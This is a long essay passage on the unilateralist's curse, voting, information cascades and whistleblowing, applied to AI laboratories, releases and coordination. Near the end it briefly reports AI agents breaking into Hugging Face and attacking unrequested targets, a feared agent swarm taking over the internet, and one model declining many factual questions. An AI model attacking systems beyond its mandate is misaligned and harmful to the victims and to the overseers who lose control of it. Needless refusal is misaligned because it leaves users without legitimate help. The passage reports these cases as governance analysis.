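Sah and Stiglitz also consider firms that choose their own standards, rather than the fixed ones assumed so far. Each firm knows that some of the projects it sees have already been rejected elsewhere, so it sets a higher bar, much as the laboratories did in the earlier threshold model. In one example, the any-one-suffices rule then does better when most projects are bad, the opposite of the result with fixed standards. This happens because errors in the example have an upper limit, so a firm can set a bar that no bad project can clear. If half of the good projects clear it, two firms find 75% of them, while a bureaucracy finds 50%. A developer can't set such a bar if there is no limit to how wrong its tests may be, so the example gives little reassurance about rare disasters.

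Requiring everyone's agreement may also discourage people from proposing anything. Sah and Stiglitz point out that inventors who expect more rejections will make the same effort only if the reward for an accepted project is larger.

*Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies committees that can choose how many approvals to require. With three evaluators of the same accuracy, a majority vote passes 93.2% of good projects and 6.8% of bad ones. Letting any one of the three decide is better than a majority vote only if the expected gain is more than 5.3 times the expected loss. In the research example it is 4.3 times, so a vote would do slightly better, at $179,000 per idea against $176,000, though a single meeting could cost more than the difference. Requiring all three to agree to a release is better than a majority vote only if the expected loss is more than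 5.3 times the expected gain, which in the release example means a harm of about 48 units or more. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* concludes that using either pure rule, approval by any one evaluator or approval by all, usually involves some inefficiency.

### A test on mutual funds

To test this theory, researchers need to know which projects an organization rejected, and few organizations keep such records. Mutual funds in the United States report their holdings every quarter, so outsiders can see which stocks each fund passed over. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) used these reports to study 153,457 purchases by 609 funds between late 2004 and early 2007. Csaszar sorted the funds by how their managers made decisions, based on descriptions from the research firm Morningstar.

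He then measured two errors: missing stocks that did well and buying stocks that did badly. He compared each fund with 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the stocks it might have bought. The scores in the table are in standard deviations, and a negative score means the fund made less of that error than chance would produce.

| Who decides | Funds | Stocks bought per quarter | Error of missing good stocks | Error of buying bad stocks |
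|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of several managers | 52 | 26.1 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| A single manager | 324 | 15.3 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| All managers together | 233 | 15.9 | −0.12 | 0.10 |

As the theory predicts, funds in which any manager could buy alone bought more stocks, missed fewer good ones and picked more bad ones than funds whose managers had to agree. Funds with a single manager fell in between on both errors, but Csaszar found no statistically significant difference between them and funds that needed agreement.

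The effect is small, since the way managers decided accounted for less than 1% of the variation in either error. The funds also chose their own structures, so other differences between them may explain part of the effect. When Morningstar named several managers but didn't say how they worked together, Csaszar assumed they had to agree, which must have put some funds in the wrong group. In some of the funds where any manager could buy, the managers ran separate parts of the portfolio and may never have judged the same stock.

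The two errors add up to about zero for all three kinds of fund, so none did better overall than random picking. For a fund, missing a dollar of profit is as bad as losing a dollar, and neither structure has an advantage. The study therefore supports the trade-off but can't show when independent action is worthwhile. Csaszar suggests letting individuals decide where missed opportunities do more harm, and requiring agreement where bad choices do more harm. In his extreme example of required agreement, new product proposals at Procter & Gamble often went through more than 40 reviews before reaching the chief executive. If each of 40 reviewers could stop a proposal and approved good ones 95% of the time, only 13% of the good ones would survive.

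### Learning from different attempts

Independent actors also try different things and can learn from each other's results. The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked in the 1990s how a scientific community should divide its labor, and whether scientists who each do what seems best to them will divide it well.

In a simple example, ten researchers each choose between two methods, only one of which can work. Method A has a 60% chance of being the right one and method B has a 40% chance, and a researcher using the right method succeeds 30% of the time. The probability that at least one researcher succeeds is 58% if all ten choose A, and 83% if six choose A and four choose B. But each researcher who wants to be on the right method will choose A.

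If they also care about credit, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it, crowded methods become less attractive. Seven researchers will choose method A and three will choose B, after which nobody gains by switching. The chance that somebody succeeds is then 81%, nearly as high as a planner could achieve, even though the researchers are somewhat selfish. According to Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Kitcher and Michael Strevens both concluded that science's existing way of giving credit serves its aims best. Hill and Stein's evidence that racing for credit makes scientists careless is a reason to doubt that this is true in every respect.

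In a 2007 paper, Zollman examines how much scientists should tell each other. He imagines four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two optimists try it. It is better, but by bad luck each gets results that would be one and a half times as likely if it were worse. When all four share these results, their estimates fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%, so everyone returns to the old treatment. Because working on the old treatment teaches them nothing about the new one, they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, her estimate would have fallen only to about 56%, and she would have continued. When the new treatment is better, both optimists get these unlucky results 16% of the time.

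Zollman then simulated larger groups 10,000 times each. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results settled on the better treatment fastest but were wrong most often. Groups arranged in a circle, where each researcher saw only two neighbors' results, were slower but more often right. When the new treatment did worse than expected, about four times as many researchers changed course in a well-connected group as in a sparsely connected one, because more of them saw the unlucky results.

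Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations under a wider range of assumptions. Zollman had assumed that the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers and a new treatment that worked 51% of the time, the circle's advantage over a fully connected group was less than two percentage points. At 52.5% or more, it disappeared. Larger groups gained little from the circle even with Zollman's original figures. A fully connected group of 100 was right 99.12% of the time after about 20 rounds, while a circle of 100 was always right but took about 1,977 rounds.

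Less communication therefore helped only where there were few researchers, each gathered little data at a time, and the options were almost equally good. Other changes to the model reverse the result. In later work by Zollman and Erich Kummerfeld, researchers who sometimes tried the option that looked worse did better when they were fully connected. Bennett Holman and Bruner found that well-connected groups also did better when some members were biased and only tried to persuade the others. This matters in AI because companies that sell models publish much of the safety research.

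In the 2016 preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation", a phrase missing from the published abstract. They say they don't know which real communities fall within the narrow range where it helps. Some questions in AI strategy may, because few groups study them and the data are thin. Even so, they suggest a better remedy, in which a few stubborn or curious researchers keep working on the option that looks worse while everybody shares results. Funders of AI safety could pay for this work.

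In every model discussed, a community needs to keep several options open for a time before it settles on one. Zollman (2009) illustrates this with research on stomach ulcers. The idea that bacteria cause ulcers was already old when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the early 1980s, and they won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that whatever keeps scientists divided can also delay agreement on a theory that has proved successful. If one method of catching deceptive models clearly worked, laboratories that kept using their own methods for the sake of independence would be making a mistake.

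Groups can also preserve variety if their members copy one another less closely. In simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members switched to any solution better than their own could outperform groups that always copied the best one. Variety may matter most when a problem is hard, which would explain why different starting points helped Anthropic's AI agents on an open research problem but not on well-studied faults.

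### Thinking separately, acting together

Independent actors also form independent opinions, and a group's average opinion is more accurate than a single member's only to the extent that members make different mistakes. If n people's errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates is as good as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 laboratories' estimates is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. It would wrongly favor a harmful project (V = −1) 8.0% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the average of three laboratories with independent errors.

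Deference can create this problem even among people who start with separate evidence. Take the 15 laboratories from the earlier example, whose private impressions are each right 75% of the time. Suppose they announce their conclusions one after another, each taking the earlier announcements into account. Once the impressions on one side outnumber those on the other by two, no single contrary impression can outweigh them, and every later laboratory repeats the majority view whatever its own evidence suggests. The group ends up wrong about 10% of the time because most of what the laboratories know never reaches it. A majority vote on their private impressions would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

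A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* recommends that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", forming their own views of the world but drawing on many people's views for important decisions. The reader adds that counting supporters can mislead. If 90% of a population takes its view from one guru, an action he dislikes looks unilateral, even if the other 10% reached the opposite conclusion in many different ways. Agreement among people who seldom agree is stronger evidence than a large number of followers.

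This would keep much of the value of independent judgment and avoid the curse, because a dissenter could argue freely but not act alone. It is hard to do in practice. As the same reader notes, someone worried about unilateral action will be tempted to discourage the dissent that leads to it. People may also put less work into an opinion they can't act on, just as Sah and Stiglitz's inventors put less work into ideas a committee will probably reject.

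Independent thinking also cannot replace independent trials. Zollman's researchers could learn about the new treatment only by using it, so if all four had accepted a majority view after the first bad results, nobody would have tested it again. Joint decisions are most valuable for actions with large and lasting consequences. Requiring them for every small experiment would prevent a group from discovering its mistakes.

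### Where independence is safest

The case for acting alone is stronger when the actor can reverse the step, the possible harm is small compared with the possible gain, the results come quickly, and the actors don't all make the same mistakes.

Reversibility favors independent action by reducing the loss from a mistake. In the release example, a harm of 30 units made requiring agreement the better rule. If the developer could withdraw the model after only a fifth of that harm, the loss would be 6, below the threshold of 9, and letting either developer decide would be better. This depends on quick results, because developers can't reverse a mistake until they notice it. Quick results also let others learn from a trial in time to change their own plans.

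Separate sources of error make independence more valuable when the other three conditions hold and more dangerous when they don't, because the choice of rule matters only when the evaluators disagree. If the two evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, they disagree about 19.2% of projects instead of 26.7%. If they share every error, they never disagree.

The table ranks five activities by these conditions, with the best case for acting alone at the top. The ratings are rough judgments.

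| Activity | Can the actor reverse it? | Possible harm | How quickly do results come? | Do actors share errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying a safety technique on a small model | Yes | The cost of the experiment | Days to months | Often, since teams read the same papers |
| Testing another developer's model for dangerous abilities | Mostly | Small, if the tests stay contained | Weeks | In part, since some tests are standard |
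| Running a public campaign | In part | Damage to allied groups | Weeks to months | Often, since groups share funders and staff |
| Selling access to the most capable model yet | The company can withdraw it, but rivals keep the lesson | Misuse, and a faster race | Weeks for misuse, longer for the race | Often, since developers use similar tests |
| Publishing the parameters of a model with new dangerous abilities | No | Possibly very large | Perhaps only after the harm | Often, for the same reason |

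Small safety experiments easily meet the first three conditions and fall short only on the fourth. Outside testing is also among the strongest cases for independent action, but after the break-in at Hugging Face, a laboratory testing hacking agents shouldn't assume that its work is reversible or that any harm would be small.

Campaigns are an intermediate case, because allies may share the blame for a failure. A group that wants to try a risky message could do so under its own name in one city, where it would soon learn how people react and a failure would harm its allies less.

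Where the two kinds of release rank depends on what other developers have already made available. The first company to sell a model with a new ability takes a risk for everyone, as OpenAI did with o1, while a company that sells a weaker model changes much less. Similarly, publishing parameters adds little danger if anyone can already download a model that does the same things, so such a release belongs much higher in the table.

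## Deferring to the group

A laboratory that doesn't trust its own judgment about a dangerous release could leave the decision to a group. Bostrom and colleagues propose a general rule for such cases, the principle of conformity. It applies to anyone who acts for the common good and could carry out or block a project whatever the others think. They should become less likely to do either alone, by enough to remove the group's bias if everybody did the same. The principle doesn't forbid lone action, because a group that held back too much would err in the opposite direction. An actor can comply by working out what the others' inaction implies and raising its own threshold, as described earlier. It can also let the group decide, either by adopting the group's opinion or by keeping its own opinion and following the group's decision.

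### Changing one's mind or only one's conduct

The best argument for adopting the group's opinion is a theorem Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two perfectly rational people start with the same probabilities and then see different evidence. If each knows the other's new probability for a claim, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal.

For example, two laboratories each initially think that publishing a model's parameters is as likely to be good as bad. Each runs a test that is right 75% of the time. One gets a favorable result and raises its probability that publishing is good to 75%, while the other gets an unfavorable result and lowers its probability to 25%. Once they exchange these figures, each can infer the other's result. The two results cancel, and both laboratories return to 50%.

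Now suppose the first laboratory started at 80% because it believes openness is usually beneficial, and the second started at 20%. They run the same tests and exchange the same results, which cancel again, so the laboratories return to 80% and 20%. They still disagree, although neither has reasoned badly. Bostrom and colleagues think the assumption of identical starting points is especially doubtful. The theorem also requires honest figures, and a company with a model to sell has a reason to distort its own.

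Bostrom and colleagues therefore also consider deferring only in action, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". As with the earlier advice to think separately and act together, the dissenter can go on arguing, but she may have to act against her own judgment. Where any one actor can go ahead alone, she only has to hold back. In the spoiler case, where any one actor can block the group, she has to take part, for example by ratifying a treaty that she thinks harmful. That is a lot to ask of anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it.

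People with different moral theories could accept a norm of deferring to the group. Rule consequentialists, who judge an act by the rules that would work best if people generally accepted them, might treat it as a real moral principle. Others could treat it as a guide that makes them more likely to serve the common good.

### Four norms

The easiest norm to adopt is to obey existing laws and customs, if general obedience would remove the bias. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice. Bostrom and colleagues think this may have helped. But when journals screen separately, a rejected author can submit to another, as the horsepox researchers did. National laws have the same weakness, since the country with the most favorable view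 of a project is the most likely to allow it. Existing institutions may also be biased.

Another norm gives the decision to one arbitrary member. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, the tallest person able to act does what he thinks best, and everybody else holds back. Using height solves the earlier problem of how laboratories that have never spoken can pick the same decision-maker, although they would still need to know who the others are. The group then errs only as often as that member does, which depends heavily on who it is. In the earlier example of four thorough laboratories and a hasty one, a thorough laboratory would publish a harmful model (V = −1) 2.3% of the time and the hasty one 30.9%. Bostrom and colleagues think it very unlikely that people would accept such a rule.

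A more acceptable norm is to press for a majority vote among those able to act, follow the result and encourage others to follow it. For this to work, the actors must be able to find and talk to one another, and they must keep their word. If four of five laboratories abide by the vote but the fifth publishes whenever its own estimate is favorable, the chance of a harmful release at V = −1 rises from 3.1% to 17.0%.

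When a vote is impossible, an actor can imagine one and go ahead only if it predicts that a majority would approve. This requires no communication, but it helps only if the actor has some sign that it is unusually optimistic, such as news that others considered going ahead and declined. Suppose good and bad projects are equally common, and a laboratory deciding whether to publish knows only that its own estimate is favorable. The project is then probably good, so the laboratory should expect most of the others to have favorable estimates too. Five laboratories that reason this way will publish just as often as five that never think about one another.

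### What a majority vote gains

The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet worked out why voting can be reliable. His jury theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. As an odd-numbered group grows, the probability that its majority is right then rises toward certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

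Each of the five laboratories wrongly favors publishing a model with V = −1 with probability p = 0.159. A majority errs when three, four or five of them do:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 3.1%

When any one laboratory can publish, the figure is 57.8%. The table compares this with other ways of deciding. The last column uses the assumptions of the earlier threshold example, in which a group that always knew the true value would average 0.40.

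| How five laboratories decide | Harmful release when V = −1 | Missed release when V = +1 | Average result over all projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can publish | 57.8% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| One laboratory decides for all | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.28 |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.35 |
| They act on the average of their estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.36 |

Pooling the estimates improves little on a vote, as *Unilateralist*, a mailing-list post about the model, also reports. This is convenient because a company can vote yes or no without showing competitors its tests. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* also concludes that even careful reasoners would do far better with a majority vote.

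These gains depend on independent errors, which secret ballots don't guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters who never influence one another can still err together because they saw the same evidence or learned the same methods. If the laboratories' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a majority of the five approves the harmful release 10.6% of the time. Even with an unlimited number of such laboratories, a majority would approve it 7.9% of the time, because adding voters can't correct for flaws in the evidence they share. A vote is still much safer than letting any one of the five publish alone, which leads to a harmful release 41.4% of the time at that correlation.

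### Who should vote

Bostrom and colleagues' voting norm gives a vote to those able to carry out the project, partly because they are often easy to identify. This can skew the result, since people who thought the project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it. The norm can also seem unfair. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors, two of whom favor a project that would affect millions of people, almost all of whom oppose it.

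Another possibility is to choose voters for their competence. Adding two evaluators who are right only 55% of the time to the earlier group of three would cut the reliability of its majority verdict from 93.2% to 88.3%. The newcomers could improve the verdict without being as good as the original three, but each would have to be right about 70% of the time. It is hard to know who is competent, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others but rejects rule by experts, because nobody can identify the experts beyond reasonable doubt and those left out could fairly object. AI companies would presumably say that only they understand their models, which is partly true, but they also benefit from saying so.

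Giving a vote to everyone affected can work surprisingly well. If 101 members of the public are each right 55% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 84% of the time, as often as one laboratory. But people who get their information from the same few headlines don't make independent errors, and the public can't judge a secret without learning it.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise the case of a nation that wants to vote on a shared climate project but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Unlike the other voters, this nation would not be giving up any of its freedom to act. The others could fairly exclude it, which might encourage nations to accept the results of such votes. Excluding it would not stop the project, though, and a nation without a vote has less reason to explain its plans.

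### When everyone copies someone else

When people defer to one another's beliefs, their group can end up with less information than its members have. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) imagine people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has private evidence and sees what earlier people did, but not why. The first person follows her own evidence. If the second person's evidence points the other way, the two pieces of evidence cancel and he tosses a coin. Once the first two have made the same choice, everyone after should copy them, much as in the earlier example of laboratories announcing their conclusions in turn.

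If each person's evidence is right 75% of the time, a cascade begins within the first two choices in 81% of cases. The group eventually settles on the right choice only 81% of the time, however many people join. The laboratories erred less, about 10% of the time, because a laboratory with evenly balanced evidence followed its own impression instead of tossing a coin.

Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a paper that a journal has rejected. A referee at the next journal who hears of this will lean toward rejecting the paper too, and after two rejections a third referee will lean further that way, so a good paper could become unpublishable. Editors who deferred completely to earlier rejections would have stopped the horsepox paper, but they would also have stopped good papers that the first referee wrongly rejected.

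Speaking order also matters. If the best-informed person goes first, everyone follows, even if that person's evidence is only slightly better than theirs. In the model, later people would do better if the first person's evidence were slightly worse than theirs, because the second person would then rely on his own evidence. A group that wants to use what its members know should therefore hear from its least expert members first, or have everyone write down their views before anyone speaks.

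Cascades are also fragile. Since everyone after the first few people is only copying, one new piece of public evidence can break a long cascade, even if it is slightly weaker than what each person knows privately. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' example with 75% accuracy, an average of one public release of information per 1,000 people raises the chance of being in the right cascade from 81% to 86%, and ten releases raise it to 98%. Published tests by government evaluators could similarly raise the chance that AI developers end up in the right cascade. But a noisy early announcement can do harm because it may discourage the first people from using their own evidence.

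Copying a single authority has much the same effect, since a majority may only be repeating one person's view. Suppose 15 laboratories are each right 75% of the time, and 14 of them copy the other one's judgment half the time. Their majority is wrong 22% of the time, compared with less than 2% if they all judged separately. Even if the leader is right 95% of the time, the majority is wrong 4.5% of the time. Estlund, in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that opinion leaders do not by themselves rule out independence, so the presence of a respected figure isn't enough reason to discount a vote. The vote should be discounted if voters make mistakes together more often than chance would produce.

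### Objectors and secrets

Someone who fears the curse may try to stop others from acting, but if one objection is enough to stop a project, objecting is also a unilateral act. American lawyers speak of a heckler's veto when one hostile listener can silence a speaker. Five readers who can each block a good draft (V = +1) will stop it 57.8% of the time, as often as the five governments stopped the treaty in the earlier example. If blocking takes a majority, they will stop it only 3.1% of the time. An author with many readers should therefore expect somebody to object, and should ask how many object and how many of the others have considered the danger.

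Voting on whether to publish is harder when the information itself is dangerous. If only experts can see why a draft is dangerous, other readers will outvote them unless they explain, and the explanation may reveal what they wanted to hide. A vote held after publication comes too late, as it would if someone's home address had been published.

Bostrom and colleagues begin their paper with a case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most think publication too risky, but one mentions the discovery at a conference. If a single scientist had made the discovery, consulting colleagues would have let more people reveal it. Acting alone, she would wrongly publish a finding with V = −1 in 15.9% of cases. If she tells four colleagues and all five follow a majority vote, that falls to 3.1%. If just one of the four ignores the vote and acts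 on their own judgment, it rises to 17.0%, slightly worse than asking nobody. She should therefore choose people who will follow the vote, and start with questions that don't give away the method.

### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers are the hardest exception to the principle. They act against the apparent judgment of nearly everyone who knows what they know, so if they followed the principle, they would usually keep quiet, as Daniel Ellsberg would have. Yet whistleblowing is useful because colleagues often stay silent for reasons unrelated to the common good.

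Colleagues' silence is weaker evidence of safety when they are afraid to speak out. Suppose ten colleagues have separately seen the same evidence, and none would speak out unless there were a real danger. If each has a 50% chance of speaking out when there is a danger, the silence of all ten divides the odds of danger by about 1,000. If fear lowers that chance to 5%, their silence reduces the odds by only about 40%. An employee whose colleagues are afraid should therefore give their silence much less weight. Laws that protect whistleblowers would make silence stronger evidence, and so give employees more reason to defer.

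A whistleblowing employee who publishes a secret decides the matter for everyone, while one who reports to a regulator asks somebody else to check. Reporting to a regulator is like the earlier example of a project that must pass two independent tests, so an employee can reasonably do it on weaker evidence than she would need before going to the press.

American law only partly protects AI employees who raise concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary whistleblower laws cover people who report violations of the law, but many of the dangers that worry AI employees aren't illegal yet. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in company equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12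 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and colleagues who are also unsure may well keep quiet.

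Several states have begun to act on AI whistleblowing. California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, includes whistleblower protections, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Connecticut has adopted protections and rules on reporting risks inside a company, according to *United States*, a summary by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. New York's attorney general has invited insiders at AI companies to file confidential complaints about unsafe or illegal conduct, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. Such a portal gives employees an alternative to going to the press.

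Federal protection was still a proposal in early November 2026. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 and tried to speed through the Senate in late September 2026. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, even if the company broke no law. That last protection would close much of the gap. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would also protect whistleblowers but would override some state laws on disclosing risks and reporting incidents.

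### The argument within AI safety

Many people in AI safety learned about the curse through effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. An entry on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, advises groups to adopt a decision procedure, talk before acting, or create a norm of deferring to other members' "beliefs or actions". It presents deferring in belief and in action as alternatives, but deferring in belief risks a cascade, in which members copy each other's views instead of adding their own evidence. Members who defer only in action keep their own views, so the group doesn't lose their evidence.

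Critics think the advice to defer already does damage. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people invoke the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting. Others complain that the advice makes conformity easy to enforce, because the group can punish a dissenter at once but may not learn for years that she was right. One reader of the essay doubts that committees decide well at all, and cites an old argument that a chairman must listen to the members and then decide alone. That need not bring back the curse, because a chairman who acts on the average of the members' honest estimates errs less often than a majority vote.

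Another reader argues that the curse applies especially well to effective altruists because, as the model assumes, they share an idea of the common good. But people who share values often share funders, training and reading too, so the agreement of ten safety organizations may be little stronger evidence than the agreement of two independent ones. Someone who disagrees with all ten still has reason not to take an irreversible step alone, but their number gives her little reason to change her mind.

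## Consultation and joint institutions

Someone who shouldn't act alone can at least consult others first. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents, into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned to object. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted others, found that nobody could rule out the danger, and postponed that part of the experiment.

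In the model of the curse, a scientist deciding alone goes ahead with a harmful project (V = −1) 15.9% of the time. Averaging her estimate with one independent colleague's lowers this to 7.9%, and with two colleagues' to 4.2%. If she consults one colleague whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with hers, the rate falls only to 12.4%, so she gains more by asking someone who works differently. A colleague may also tell her that another team has already tried the experiment.

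Consultation, however, improves only the decisions of the laboratories that take part. If four of five laboratories form pairs and each pair acts on its joint estimate, while the fifth consults nobody, the chance of a harmful release falls from 57.8% to 28.6%. The fifth laboratory is one of the publishers in more than half of those harmful releases. Joint norms, shared tests, agreements between companies, and laws put progressively more pressure on a laboratory that does not consult others.

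### What private discussion costs

Consultation about dangerous information usually has to be private, so outsiders can't correct it or build on it. In 2019 a technical safety researcher who had seen a few private documents on AI governance noticed that they all seemed to rest on the assumption that a company could build safe and competitive advanced AI at a reasonable cost. On that assumption, the main problem was to stop companies from skimping on safety. Many technical researchers doubted the assumption, and if they were right, the world might need to slow AI down or stop it. But some of them also shared their doubts only in private. The sample of documents was small, but the two groups could hardly have settled the disagreement without reading each other's arguments.

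Software security uses a compromise between secrecy and disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw commonly tells the maker in private and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the maker has repaired it. The deadline keeps the maker from using secrecy to avoid repairing the flaw. This suits flaws that somebody can repair, but a method for making a virus deadlier is as dangerous after 90 days as before. A group that discusses such a method can still publish its general reasoning and the fact that it met, and withhold only the method.

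### Two agreements among biologists

In 1974 Berg asked his whole field to do what he had done. He and ten colleagues, writing for a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The committee had no power to punish anybody, but as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied.

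The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They replaced the moratorium with precautions that increased with the risk, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

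The moratorium dealt with the curse, because scientists who thought their own experiments were safe still waited for the group. It also dealt with rivalry, because nobody lost a discovery to a competitor by waiting. But conditions were unusually favorable: few laboratories could do the experiments, many depended on the same funder, and the pause was short and covered specific work. Nobody yet had a product to sell, and Genentech, which turned the technique into an industry, opened only in 1976. The organizers also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering people off the agenda, and critics have complained ever since that scientists decided among themselves a question that concerned everyone.

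The journals' agreement on dangerous papers was looser than the moratorium, which had covered the experiment itself, wherever a scientist did it. In February 2003 the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other journals published a joint statement accepting that a paper's potential harm may sometimes outweigh its benefit. In such cases, the authors should change the paper or the journal should not publish it. Each editor still made that judgment alone. The statement also could not bind journals founded later, such as *PLOS One*, which accepted the horsepox paper after other journals had turned it down. A panel that decided for all the journals would have closed this gap, but its mistakes would have applied to all of them.

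### Shared warnings and shared tests

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an association for such exchanges, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models' safeguards, threats, and worrying capabilities. The agreement directly addresses honest errors like that of the laboratory in the earlier example, whose tests missed an easy way to remove the safeguards. Anthropic has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, tricks that get a model past its safeguards, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*.

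Companies share such warnings readily because a competitor's disaster can damage them all, and a warning about a flaw reveals little of commercial value. The exchange is private, so outsiders can't tell how much is shared. All six companies are American, and the agreement did nothing to warn a Chinese developer such as Moonshot.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025 by running their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but judged OpenAI's o3 about as well behaved as its own models or better. Having a rival test a model with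 different methods reduces the errors a company makes by relying on its own. Because the models were already public, though, the results couldn't affect the decisions to release them. Shortly before publication, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, but made an exception for safety tests.

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American and British government institutes access to major models for testing before release. The institutes test rivals' models on the same exercises, which gives the public and legislators common facts to argue over. However, the developers will share any mistake the evaluators make, and they may all fail to notice a faulty test. Testing also doesn't stop a release by itself. CAISI and AISI examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the model's weights, but they had no authority over the company.

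These measures aim to prevent accidents. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* argues that companies' policies neglect what happens when prevention fails, because whoever pays for joint preparation shares the benefit with the whole industry. It proposes commitments made in advance, shared procedures, and permanent places to meet, drawing on nuclear safety, pandemic planning and the protection of critical infrastructure. American nuclear utilities, for example, set up a joint inspection body within a year of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

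The Hugging Face break-in fits this diagnosis. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, 2026, but OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. That delay might have been shorter if there had been a standing contact point and companies had committed in advance to check their logs after any such report. In September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, a first step on the same problem between governments.

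### Pacing the frontier

The employees' petition *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, in case the world needs one. It did not call for a slowdown itself. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun human understanding and control. They asked for an international effort because, they wrote, companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone.

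John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. In a stag hunt, a laboratory willing to hold back will do so only if it believes that the others are willing too, and that they believe the same of it. Without that common knowledge, five laboratories that are each privately convinced will keep racing. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

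On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. This is his own estimate, and Anthropic sells such systems, but the slowdown he asked for would also have had a downside for his company.

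Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that year were too weak to show the faults that worry him. Current models show them, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

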